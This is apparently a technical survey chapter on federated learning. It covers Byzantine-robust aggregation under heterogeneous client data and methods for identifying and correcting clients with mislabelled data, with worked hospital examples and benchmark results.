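Some bounds contain $\delta^2$ instead of $\delta$ because they measure heterogeneity by $H$, the largest gap between two honest clients' gradients, instead of the average squared difference $\zeta^2$. In the example, $H$ is 10 and the two possible optima are $\delta H = 4$ apart, so the squared gradient is at least $\delta^2H^2/4$, which is again 4. Since $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)H^2$, or roughly $\delta H^2$ when the unusual group is small, $\delta\zeta^2$ and $\delta^2H^2$ describe about the same error. They differ much only if one measure stays fixed while $\delta$ changes. When $\delta$ falls from 10% to 1%, the bound falls 100-fold for fixed $H$ but tenfold for fixed $\zeta^2$,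 because a fixed average lets a rarer group be more extreme. The limit $\delta A$ for mislabelled clients also becomes $\delta^2A^2$ when squared, since $A$ describes the worst client rather than the average one.

### When the breakdown point falls below one half

A fixed $\zeta^2$ is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from least-squares regression in which one client's gradient is $w$ and the other's is always 0. Their average squared difference from the mean is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore lets heterogeneity grow with the average gradient:

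$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 + B^2\|\nabla F(w)\|^2$$

The two-client example satisfies this with $\zeta = 0$ and $B = 1$, because the average gradient is $w/2$. Under this assumption, the paper proved that an algorithm can guarantee a limited error only if

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The breakdown point is one half for $B = 0$, one third for $B = 1$ and one sixth for $B = 2$. A group of 30 clients can therefore include at most 14, 9 or 4 bad ones, respectively.

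An example with three clients shows where the one-third limit comes from. One client's loss is lowest at 0, another's is lowest at 1,000, and the third's is almost flat. Either of the first two could be the bad one, and the third client's updates don't show which. The two honest clients have gradients of about $g$ and 0, which corresponds to $B = 1$. An example for $B = 2$ has six clients, four of them with almost flat losses. A single bad client can again cancel the only honest client whose loss is not almost flat. The 1,000 could be replaced by any larger number, so the error has no limit.

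Below the breakdown point, some error still remains. The squared gradient is at least

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,\zeta^2$$

When four of 30 clients are bad, this is $0.05\,\zeta^2$ for $B = 0$, $0.06\,\zeta^2$ for $B = 1$ and $0.17\,\zeta^2$ for $B = 2$.

For gradient descent with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues proved an upper limit of $\kappa\zeta^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. This limit holds only if $\kappa B^2 < 1$. A rule with the lowest possible coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, would meet this condition up to the breakdown point, but they knew of no such rule. The trimmed mean's proven coefficient with one bad client in 25 is 0.27. For $B = 2$, that makes $\kappa B^2$ about 1.09, so the guarantee fails with 4% bad clients, far below the breakdown point of one sixth.

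$B$ is also hard to determine. For convex losses the paper shows that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is always large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the steepest curvature of any client's loss and $\mu$ is the gentlest curvature of the average loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu = 10$, this formula gives $B^2 = 19$ and a breakdown point of about 5%. The true $B$ may be much smaller.

An experiment on MNIST supports a lower breakdown point. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine bad clients reversed the sign of their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were bad, even though the server mixed neighbouring updates first. A quarter is the breakdown point for $B^2 = 2$. The results show that "any $f$ below $n/2$" is poor guidance for an operator whose clients hold very different data, though the failure of four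 rules does not prove that every algorithm would fail.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to make the updates more alike before the robust rule sees them. In each round the server

1. shuffles the updates,
2. divides them into buckets of $b$ updates each (the last one may be smaller),
3. averages each bucket, and
4. applies the median or another robust rule to the bucket averages.

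With $b = 2$, the five hospitals' updates are split into two pairs and one single update. If the single update is a 10, the bucket averages are always 0, 5 and 10, so their median is 5. If it is a 0, the median is 5 in two cases out of three and 0 in the third. The server therefore gets 5 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest. The long-run average is 4, which happens to equal the true mean, so the two unusual hospitals regain their influence.

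The drawback of bucketing is that one bad update corrupts the average of its whole bucket. Averaging $b$ updates divides the expected squared distance between honest buckets by $b$, but the fraction of bad buckets can be $b$ times the fraction of bad clients. If the last two hospitals are Byzantine and send 1,000 each, the plain median still returns 0. With bucketing, the server gets 500 in 80% of rounds.

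Karimireddy and colleagues tested pairs on the unbalanced digits described above and against mimic, the copying attack from the previous section. The bad clients choose an honest client whose updates are extreme in the direction in which honest updates vary most. No filter can recognise the copies, since they are genuine updates. If one of the three hospitals that sent 0 is a copy, the honest values are 0, 0, 10 and 10. Their average is 5, but the median of all five is still 0. In the test of mimic, five of 25 clients were bad and all digits were equally common. These are the accuracies when clients hold different digits:

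| Rule | No bad clients | No bad clients, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The accuracies under mimic are lower partly because training lasted 600 rounds instead of 4,500. No robust rule beat plain averaging by more than 0.1 points in any column, so these tests show how much lost accuracy bucketing recovers, but not that a robust rule was worth using in them. Centred clipping lost almost no accuracy, possibly because its radius was large enough to leave most updates unchanged.

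In a separate test, two of 20 clients had flipped labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always chose one of those two. With larger buckets, it chose among the clients more evenly.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object in *Fixing by Mixing* that bucketing depends on chance, because its random shuffle can spread the bad updates over many buckets. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule. Like Krum, this requires comparing every pair of updates.

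If the server allows for one bad client in the five-hospital example, it replaces each update with the average of that update and its three nearest neighbours. Each 0 is averaged with the two other 0s and a 10, so it becomes 2.5. Each 10 is averaged with the other 10 and two 0s, so it becomes 5. The median of 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 5 is 2.5, which is closer to the true mean of 4 than the plain median of 0.

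Mixing does even better when a client really is bad. Suppose the updates are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 1,000, and only the last is bad. Mixing changes each of the first four to 2.5 and the last to 252.5. The median is then 2.5, exactly the average of the honest updates. Bucketing would return 0, 5 or 10, depending on the shuffle.

If the server allows for two bad clients, however, it replaces each update with an average of three. The zeros stay at 0, and so does the median. Every rule with a finite $\kappa$ has to return 0, since the three zeros could be the entire honest group. Protecting against two bad clients in five therefore means ignoring the updates from the two unusual hospitals.

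Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

With 25 clients, the median's proven coefficient falls from 4.4 to 1.8 if one client is bad, but rises from 7.1 to 16.2 if five are. The formula cannot show an improvement for any rule when more than one client in nine is bad.

The experiments were more favourable than the formula. In the test with 17 clients, four of them bad, described in the previous section, these were the lowest accuracies across the five attacks:

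| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, although it still lost 19 to 28 points compared with training without bad clients. Bucketing made the geometric median worse. Seventeen clients in pairs make nine buckets, and four bad clients can spoil four of them, the most that any rule can tolerate. Having nine buckets also explains why the median and the trimmed mean have identical figures, because cutting four values from each end leaves only the middle one.

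The comparison on small photographs (CIFAR-10), with two bad clients in 17, may be less fair to bucketing. When the bad clients shifted their updates slightly, bucketing with either median stayed close to 10% accuracy on moderately uneven data, no better than guessing, while mixing did much better. *Fixing by Mixing* reports that the median and the trimmed mean were again equivalent, which with two bad clients implies buckets of at least three, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues recommend buckets of two. They also found that bucketing helped almost every rule against this attack, but they fixed the shift at about a quarter of a standard deviation, while *Fixing by Mixing* tuned the attack's strength.

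### Sampling clients and taking many local steps

When the server picks only some clients per round, the rule must tolerate samples with a larger share of bad clients than the population has. If 10% of a large population is bad, the sample of 27 clients calculated earlier almost certainly avoids a bad majority, but the rule must tolerate up to 13 bad clients in it. The lowest possible $\kappa$ is then 13, compared with 0.125 if exactly 10% of each sample were bad. Because the remaining error is proportional to $\kappa\zeta^2$, such a guarantee is nearly useless when clients' data differ.

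Larger samples fix this but require more communication. By the same formula, sampling 67 clients per round keeps the bad fraction below one third, the breakdown point for $B = 1$, and lowers the smallest possible $\kappa$ to about 1. Keeping the bad fraction below one sixth, the breakdown point for $B = 2$, takes about 600 clients per round, and $\kappa$ is then at least 0.25.

The gains from sampling more clients eventually level off. Allouah and colleagues, who derived the formula in their 2024 paper on client sampling, calculated that with 1,000 clients, 20% of them bad, sampling about a fifth of the clients for 500 rounds gives an error of the best possible order. Sampling more than that reduces the error by at most a constant factor. In their test on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), with 30 bad clients out of 150, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Their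 formula gives 57 as the number needed for a 99% guarantee, so it is somewhat cautious.

The same paper discusses a proposal by Malinovsky and colleagues (2023) to clip updates so that even a round in which most participating clients are bad does limited harm. That analysis relies on occasional rounds in which all clients take part. If such a round happens with probability $p$, the remaining error is of the order $\zeta^2/p$, which is large when full participation is rare.

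Taking many local steps has two opposing effects. Each client moves further towards the optimum for its own data, so honest updates spread out and a bad one is easier to hide. On the other hand, an update made of $E$ steps averages $E$ stochastic gradients, which reduces its noise. Allouah and colleagues proved that the second effect wins if clients shrink the step size in proportion to $1/E$. The error that remains after long training is then of the order

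$$\kappa\left(\frac VE + \zeta^2\right)$$

When they raised $E$ from 5 to 35 in this way, accuracy under the stronger attacks improved on both FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. The clients computed seven times as many gradients to move roughly the same distance, so the benefit resembles that of a larger batch. Local steps do not reduce $\zeta^2$, and with a fixed step size, drift adds a term that grows as $\eta^2E^2\zeta^2$.

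### Can better rules or different models avoid the bound?

The two-explanations argument assumes that different honest clients are best served by different models. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a large enough model may fit everyone's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so $\zeta = 0$ and only the $B$ term remains. As training proceeds, the honest updates become more alike and a bad one stands out. The group proved convergence to a point where the honest clients' average gradient is zero if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. With 10% bad clients and $c = 1$, $B^2$ would have to be below 0.17, whereas the later breakdown formula would allow any $B^2$ below 8. Karimireddy and colleagues also measured $B^2$ and found that it fell as they widened the network.

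In the hospital example, this would work if the records showed which group each patient belonged to, because one model could then predict 0 for some patients and 10 for others. But if two hospitals give different labels to identical records, no model can fit both.

A 2026 rule by Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, stays within the bound. It corrects a weakness of centred clipping, in which every distant update still moves the result by $R/n$ in each step, where $R$ is the clipping radius. The truncated-quadratic rule gives such an update no weight at all:

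$$v \leftarrow v + \frac1n\sum_{i:\ \|\Delta_i-v\|\le R}(\Delta_i-v)$$

In a two-parameter example with ten honest clients around $(0,0)$ and nine bad ones around $(10,10)$, clipping moved away from the honest average even when it started there, while the new rule converged to that average.

The proof tolerates any fraction of bad clients below one half, but it assumes a fixed limit on heterogeneity (the case $B = 0$) and a radius given by

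$$R^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\|v-\bar\Delta\|^2 + \text{honest spread}\right)$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the honest average. The server knows neither $\bar\Delta$ nor the spread, so the paper adds a method for estimating the radius. The five hospitals show why no estimate can always be right. Set $\delta = 0.4$ and start at 4. If everyone is honest, the formula gives a radius of 6, which just includes the two tens, and the result stays at 4. If the tens are bad, the radius is 4.9, the rule excludes them, and the result moves to 0. The correct radius depends on the very question the server cannot answer. Wang and colleagues describe their rule as order-optimal, which means that it matches the lower bound up to a constant. Its advantage is against distant outliers, since a bad update inside the radius keeps its full weight.

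Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, ask where $\zeta$ and $B$ come from. In their linear model, client $i$'s data follow its own true parameters $\theta_i$ plus noise, and each client draws $m$ fresh examples per round. They proved that $B^2$ is then of the order $1/m$, up to logarithmic factors. Larger batches can therefore satisfy $\kappa B^2 < 1$ for any fixed $\kappa$, and the breakdown point returns to one half. But the error still contains

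$$\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{(n-f)^2}\sum_{i,j\ \text{honest}}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2$$

which neither more rounds nor more data can remove.

This is consistent with the breakdown point of $1/(2+B^2)$ because the proof assumes that every honest client's inputs have the same covariance (the identity matrix), so all their losses curve equally. That rules out the almost flat losses that lowered the breakdown point to one third. The proof also assumes fresh, independent examples in every round, which suits a steady stream of sensor data better than a hospital that reuses the same records.

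*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, the other 2026 paper by Toso and colleagues, removes the lasting error by no longer requiring one model for all clients. Clients share the part of the network that turns inputs into features, but each keeps its own final layer (its head). In each round, a client fits its head to one batch of data and computes a gradient for the shared part on a second, independent batch. The server applies a robust rule with momentum to the shared part only. In the example, three hospitals could have heads that predict 0 and two could have heads that predict 10, while all of them agree on the features.

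Toso and colleagues proved that the remaining error shrinks with more rounds and more data per client, and that heterogeneity adds no permanent error. The proof requires one set of features that suits every honest client, a $\kappa$ below a threshold, and each client to fit its own head exactly. Several of its conditions hold only near the correct features. The lower bound still applies to anyone who needs a single model, for example to serve a new hospital that has no labelled records to fit a head with.

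## Can unreliable clients be identified and their labels corrected?

A hospital that has mislabelled a third of its scans still has useful scans. A robust aggregation rule cannot recover those scans, because it only limits how far the hospital's update moves the model. If the server could detect that the labels are the problem, the hospital could correct them and contribute fully. That requires identifying which clients have bad labels, and then which labels are wrong, without anyone outside each hospital seeing its data.

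### What can give a noisy client away

Neural networks fit the regular patterns in their data before they memorise individual wrong labels. Early in training, an example with a wrong label therefore tends to have a high loss, and a client with many wrong labels produces an unusual model. Several signals follow from this:

| Signal | What it needs | What the server learns besides the shared model |
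|---|---|---|
| Loss of the client's model on trusted data | Clean data on the server that resemble the clients' data | Each client's update |
| Agreement in direction with a trusted update | The same | Each client's update |
| Distance from the other clients' models | Mostly sound clients with similar data | Each client's update |
| Spread of the client's predictions | Extra computation on the client | One number per client |
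| Average loss for each class | A partly trained model | One number per class, and which classes the client lacks |
| The model's confidence in each example | A partly trained model | One number per example |
| History of any of these | Clients that return often | A record tied to the client's identity |

The server computes the first three signals from individual updates, so they are incompatible with secure aggregation. Clients compute and report the next three themselves, so a Byzantine client can falsely report a good score. These signals therefore help against careless labelling but offer little protection against sabotage.

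### Trusted data on the server

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on a small, clean dataset of its own, just as a client would. This gives a trusted update $\Delta_0$. The server then scores each client by the angle between its update and the trusted one:

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 from 90 degrees onwards. The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them with the scores as weights:

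$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Under FLTrust, an attacker gains nothing by sending a very long update, and an update that points against the trusted one has no effect. Like BR-DRAG, which also uses trusted data, FLTrust does not need an honest majority. With fewer than 100 trusted examples and 60% of clients colluding in an attack designed to defeat it, its error rate on handwritten digits was 4%, the same as FedAvg's without an attack. The digits in that test were evenly distributed across clients, which makes honest updates easy to recognise.

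Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well if the trusted data do not differ too much from the clients' data overall. FLTrust gives no weight to an honest update more than 90 degrees from the update computed on the trusted data, whereas BR-DRAG would keep part of it. FLTrust could therefore exclude a group of patients missing from the trusted set.

*Federated learning with noisy labels*, a review by Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes two later methods that use trusted data in other ways. ClipFL counts how often each client's model does badly on a clean validation set and excludes the clients with the highest counts. Aorta weights clients by how closely their models agree with a clean reference model. The review lists the need for trusted data as a weakness of client scoring.

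### Finding noisy clients by the spread of their predictions

*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) needs no trusted data to identify clients with wrong labels. A ten-class classifier outputs ten probabilities for each image, which form a point in ten-dimensional space. After training on correct labels, these points cluster around ten corners, one for each class. Wrong labels pull points away from the corners in many directions, so the clusters fill more dimensions.

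The number of dimensions determines how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from a prediction to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $r_k$ the largest, the estimated dimension is

$$-\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

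Each client averages this over its examples and reports the result, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). FedCorr then works as follows:

1. Clients train one at a time. Each receives the current model, trains it and returns it with a LID score, and the server passes the model on to the next client.
2. Once every client has had a turn, the server adds the new scores to each client's earlier ones. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to the totals and classes the clients under the higher curve as noisy.
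3. Each noisy client fits a similar two-part mixture to the losses of its own examples. The share in the high-loss part is its estimated noise level.
4. The client replaces the labels of its highest-loss examples with the shared model's predictions, but only where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. The process then returns to step 1, for five passes in total on CIFAR-10.
5. The server trains the model further on clients with an estimated noise level below 10%. The other clients use the improved model to relabel more examples.
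6. All clients take part in ordinary FedAvg with the new labels.

The main test divided the small photographs of CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients. Noisy clients gave random labels to between half and all of their images. These are the highest accuracies in any round, averaged over five runs:

| Noisy clients | FedAvg | FedCorr | FedCorr without relabelling | FedCorr without one-client rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
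| None | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 86.1% |
| 40% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 93.6% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 81.2% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 72.7% |

FedCorr improved accuracy by almost 19 points in the noisiest case, but relabelling accounted for less than two of those points. Removing the rounds in which clients train one at a time lowered accuracy far more than removing relabelling did. Accuracy fell by almost eight points even when every label was correct, so these rounds seem to improve training in general and not just its resistance to noise.

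When 60% of clients were noisy and the data was most uneven, FedCorr raised accuracy from 67.8% to 81.6%. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million shop photographs whose labels were already unreliable, it raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 72.6%.

The LID score itself reveals little about a client's data. Xu and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method in which clients exchange the average features of each class, which could help someone reconstruct the raw data. The one-client rounds are a bigger privacy problem because the server's new model is then that client's model, with no other updates for secure aggregation to combine it with. These rounds also require every client to be available several times in a fixed sequence, which a group of hospitals could arrange but a phone network could not.

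Adding up scores over time makes noisy clients easier to separate, but a client that joins late has a low total and can be mistaken for a clean one. Dong and colleagues describe FedDC, an extension of FedCorr that initially treats new clients as noisy and refines the estimate as training goes on.

### Comparing losses class by class

A single score per client can mislead the server when clients see different kinds of cases. *FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer hospital and a general hospital. Suppose the shared model has mostly seen healthy patients, so with correct labels its average loss is 0.2 on healthy cases and 1.0 on malignant ones. The average loss is then 0.84 at a cancer hospital where 80% of cases are malignant, and 0.28 at a general hospital where 10% are. If the general hospital mislabels a tenth of its cases and each error has a loss of 3, its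 average rises only to 0.55, so the cancer hospital still looks worse even though all its labels are correct.

Separate averages for each class solve this. The cancer hospital has losses of 0.2 and 1.0, exactly like a careful general hospital, whereas the careless one has about 0.5 and 1.2 if its errors are spread evenly. FedNoRo uses this comparison in its first stage:

1. Clients train a preliminary model with FedAvg. Each client adds the logarithm of a class's share of its own data to the model's score for that class during training. This step, called logit adjustment, keeps a client with many malignant cases from teaching the model that everyone has cancer.
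2. Each client reports the model's average loss for every class in its data. If a client lacks a class, the server fills in the lowest value that any client reported.
3. The server rescales the losses in each class to run from 0 to 1, so that a difficult class does not dominate. It then fits a two-part mixture to the clients' lists of losses and classes the group with the lower losses as clean.

In the second stage, clean clients train as usual. Noisy clients minimise

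$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y_G) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \bar y)$$

where $p$ is the local model's prediction. The first term measures its mismatch with the shared model's prediction $y_G$, and the second its mismatch with the recorded label $\bar y$. As $\lambda$ grows, the client relies less on its own labels. The server also gives noisy clients less weight, depending on how far their models are from the nearest clean one.

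Wu and colleagues tested the method on two medical image datasets, ICH (brain haemorrhages) and ISIC2019 (skin lesions), and report better results than earlier methods. To make the label errors more realistic than random ones, they trained a network on the correct labels for each noisy client. They then mislabelled mostly the images that this network had difficulty classifying, choosing wrong labels to which it gave a relatively high probability.

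FedELC, the method of Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction*, takes over FedNoRo's first stage but then tries to repair the labels. For each example on a suspected client, it stores a list of adjustable probabilities, one per class, which starts with almost all the weight on the recorded label. If $y$ is this list, $y_{\text{rec}}$ its entry for the recorded label and $H(p)$ the uncertainty of the model's prediction, the client minimises

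$$\mathrm{CE}(p, y) - 0.2\,\ln y_{\text{rec}} + 0.5\,H(p)$$

The first term pulls the prediction and the learned label towards each other. The second keeps the learned label close to the recorded one, and the third favours confident predictions. Gradient descent updates the model and the labels at the same time. After the client finishes its local steps, it averages each learned label with the model's latest prediction and sharpens the result.

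Suppose an image is labeled "dog", but the model predicts "cat" with 90% probability and "dog" with 10%. Ignoring the gradient steps, the first averaging changes the learned label to 71% dog and 26% cat. If the client keeps that label for its next turn and the prediction stays the same, the second averaging changes it to 83% cat. Local training on suspected clients takes about 30% longer.

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. For the artificial errors, the noise level rose steadily from zero on the first client to 40% or 80% on the last. The figures are the share of images recognised, averaged over the ten classes, when clients' data were uneven:

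| Label errors | FedAvg | FedNoRo | FedELC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 40% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Random, up to 80% | 45.3% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| Always the same wrong class, up to 40% | 64.7% | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| Made by human annotators, about 40% | 73.4% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

Learning the labels added 0.3 to 2.3 points to FedNoRo's result, so most of the improvement over FedAvg came from steps that the label-learning method shares with FedNoRo.

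Finding the noisy clients may matter less than correcting for uneven classes. With human labeling errors, Jiang and colleagues found that the "clean" and "noisy" groups had about the same noise rate. A two-part mixture model always produces two groups, whether or not two kinds of client exist, so nearly half the clients were placed in the noisy group although their labels were no worse than anyone else's. FedELC still gained almost nine points on uneven data, but only 0.2 when the data were evenly distributed. This suggests that logit adjustment, which corrects for uneven classes, produced most of the gain. On a version with 100 classes and human errors, FedELC scored slightly below FedAvg when the data were uneven.

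### Lower weights instead of new labels

A server can also leave the labels alone and listen less to clients that seem noisy. Tsouvalas, Saeed and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony*, propose three methods under the name FedLN, and the cheapest, NA-FedAvg, works this way. It measures the model's confidence in an example $x$ by the energy score

$$\ln\sum_c e^{z_c(x)}$$

where $z_c(x)$ is the model's raw score for class $c$. In round 30, every client computes this for each of its examples, once with the model it received and once with its own trained copy, and sends both lists to the server. The server sets a threshold from the first list. The share of scores in the second list that fall below it is the client's estimated noise level $\nu_i$, and from then on the client's weight is proportional to $(1-\nu_i)\,m_i$ instead of its number of examples $m_i$.

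NA-FedAvg helps more when noisy clients have more wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 30 clients, 24 of them noisy, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 69.5% when 40% of the noisy clients' labels were wrong, and from 57.7% to 65.3% when 70% were wrong. The method also needs some clean clients to favour. At a 40% error rate, accuracy was 76.0% when a quarter of the clients were noisy and 64.0% when all of them were.

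Tam, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Noisy Client Learning*, argue against dropping noisy clients altogether. They compared the layers of models trained on clean and noisy labels and found that noise mostly damaged the later layers, while the early layers, which detect simple features, remained similar. Their method, Fed-NCL, therefore sets a separate weight for each layer.

To find noisy clients, Fed-NCL multiplies each model's squared distance from the average model by the client's average loss. It flags any client whose result is more than 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If these scores follow a bell curve, that rule flags 27% of clients even when all of them are clean, or five or six of the 20 in the experiments. The penalty is also severe. According to the text, it reduces a flagged client's influence by a factor that grows to 50, which is close to dropping the client.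 (The printed formula multiplies the weight by this factor, which would do the opposite.)

When about 30% of clients had entirely corrupted labels, Fed-NCL raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.2% to 78.0%. It also relabels the examples of clients it flags repeatedly, so the weights alone may have achieved less.

### When an unusual client looks like a bad one

Averaging the loss separately for each class protects the cancer hospital only if malignant cases look alike everywhere. Wu and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for medical images because hospitals follow standard protocols. But suppose the cancer hospital treats a rare tumour that the shared model has hardly seen, so its loss on malignant cases is 1.6 instead of 1.0. Its loss is then higher than the careless hospital's 1.2, although all its labels are correct. By the argument in the previous section, no analysis of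 the updates alone can reliably tell an unusual client from a bad one.

Relabelling can then do more harm than exclusion. If the shared model classifies the rare tumours as healthy with high confidence, FedCorr changes their labels to "healthy" and trains on them. The hospital's loss falls, as it would after a successful correction. FedCorr's confidence threshold protects these cases only if the model's confidence falls below it.

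Tsouvalas and colleagues measured how often such scores pick out mislabelled examples. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image from CIFAR-10, the energy score ranked the mislabelled one as more suspicious in 69% of cases when noisy clients had 40% wrong labels, and in 58% when they had 70%. FedCorr did so in 67% and 59% of cases. Guessing would give 50%. A method that compares each image with similar ones, using a model trained on other data without labels, was right 94% and 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 62% when 70% of the labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated in a few similar classes.

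The same experiments show how much false alarms reduce accuracy when every label is correct. FedLN's relabelling method, which gives each image the most common label among similar images, lowered accuracy on all five datasets, by 0.5 to 6.8 points. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 88.2% on satellite images and from 87.1% to 84.5% on medical tissue images. With NA-FedAvg, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 4.3 points. These figures are averages over all test images, so the loss for a rare group could be larger or smaller.

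Soft weights limit the damage from a wrong judgement. In FedNoRo, even the most distant noisy client keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its normal weight. In the example of the five hospitals that send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, if the server flags the last two and gives each 37% of its weight, the average is about 2. The right answer is 4 if all five are honest and 0 if the last two are bad, so the error is about 2 either way, which is the smallest worst-case error possible in this example. That is half the error from excluding the two hospitals if they are honest, and half the error from giving them full weight if they are bad.

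Personalised models are another answer to the objection. FedFixer, included in Dong and colleagues' review, gives each client a personalised model alongside the shared one, and each model selects low-loss examples for the other. A personalised model can learn the rare tumour from the hospital's own cases, so those cases no longer look like mistakes. However, if a hospital consistently misreads a diagnostic code, its personalised model learns the wrong labels too.

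Dong and colleagues list as a main weakness of methods that judge individual examples that they confuse difficult examples with mislabelled ones. FedSPL reduces this confusion by starting with easy examples and adding harder ones later. FedNed keeps very noisy clients in training as negative examples, and penalises the shared model for matching their unreliable predictions. If a client's data were unusual but correctly labelled, this would be worse than excluding the client.

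Jiang and colleagues suggest that clients compare the corrected labels with the originals and check only those that differ. A hospital specialist could review a short list of disputed scans without any records leaving the hospital, but few phone users would review their photographs this way.

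## Which defences work when clients are honest but their labels are wrong?

Most of the methods in the previous section beat FedAvg in their inventors' tests. But each group chose its own networks, data and kinds of error, and few compared their method with a robust aggregation rule. In later benchmarks that ran many methods under the same conditions, the methods often beat FedAvg by only a small margin and sometimes did worse.

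### Eighteen methods under the same conditions

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, compared 18 methods from four groups:

- three general methods: FedAvg, FedProx and FedExP, which lets the server take longer steps
- four robust aggregation rules: Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and RFA
- six methods for ordinary training with wrong labels, which each client runs on its own data
- five methods designed for wrong labels in federated learning, including FedNoRo and FedELC

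Two methods from the third group come up below. Co-teaching trains two networks on each client, and each network picks the low-loss examples that the other learns from. Symmetric cross-entropy changes the loss so that a label has less influence when the model assigns it a very low probability.

The benchmark had 100 clients, and the server picked ten per round. It used six datasets with three sources of label error. Jiang and colleagues added artificial errors to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and AG News (news articles on four topics). Two other versions of the CIFAR datasets were labelled by paid annotators, who got about 40% of the labels wrong. The labels of Clothing1M come from the text around pictures on shopping sites, and about 39% are wrong.

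To make the data uneven, the team drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. The results below use a parameter of 0.5, and lower values make the mixes differ more. The artificial label errors are random, and their rate rises steadily from zero on the first client to 40% or 80% on the last, so the average client has 20% or 40% wrong labels. The figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed images of a class and images wrongly assigned to it. For Clothing1M, which the team split at random, the figures are the highest accuracies in any round.

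| Method | CIFAR-10, random errors up to 40% | CIFAR-10, random errors up to 80% | CIFAR-10, human errors | CIFAR-100, random errors up to 40% | CIFAR-100, human errors | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.7 | 44.5 | 73.0 | 39.6 | 55.6 | 69.3 |
| Krum | 27.6 | 19.6 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 67.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.7 | 41.0 | 64.0 | 33.3 | 47.2 | 68.6 |
| Median | 63.4 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 27.7 | 43.7 | 69.0 |
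| RFA | 64.3 | 46.1 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| Co-teaching | 63.5 | 43.6 | 59.7 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 69.8 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 60.3 | 53.2 | 60.4 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 69.6 |
| FedNoRo | 71.3 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 40.3 | 49.5 | 70.5 |
| FedELC | 71.6 | 57.7 | 82.3 | 39.4 | 53.0 | 71.6 |

Most robust rules did worse than averaging (FedAvg). Nearly every client in this test has some wrong labels and some useful data, so there is no small group of bad clients to exclude. Krum keeps only one update out of ten. The trimmed mean, set to allow for 30% bad clients, averages only four of the ten values for each parameter. RFA, which discards no update completely, was the best of the four robust rules, but across the 24 image settings with artificial errors, it scored higher than FedAvg in 11, lower in 12 and the same in one.

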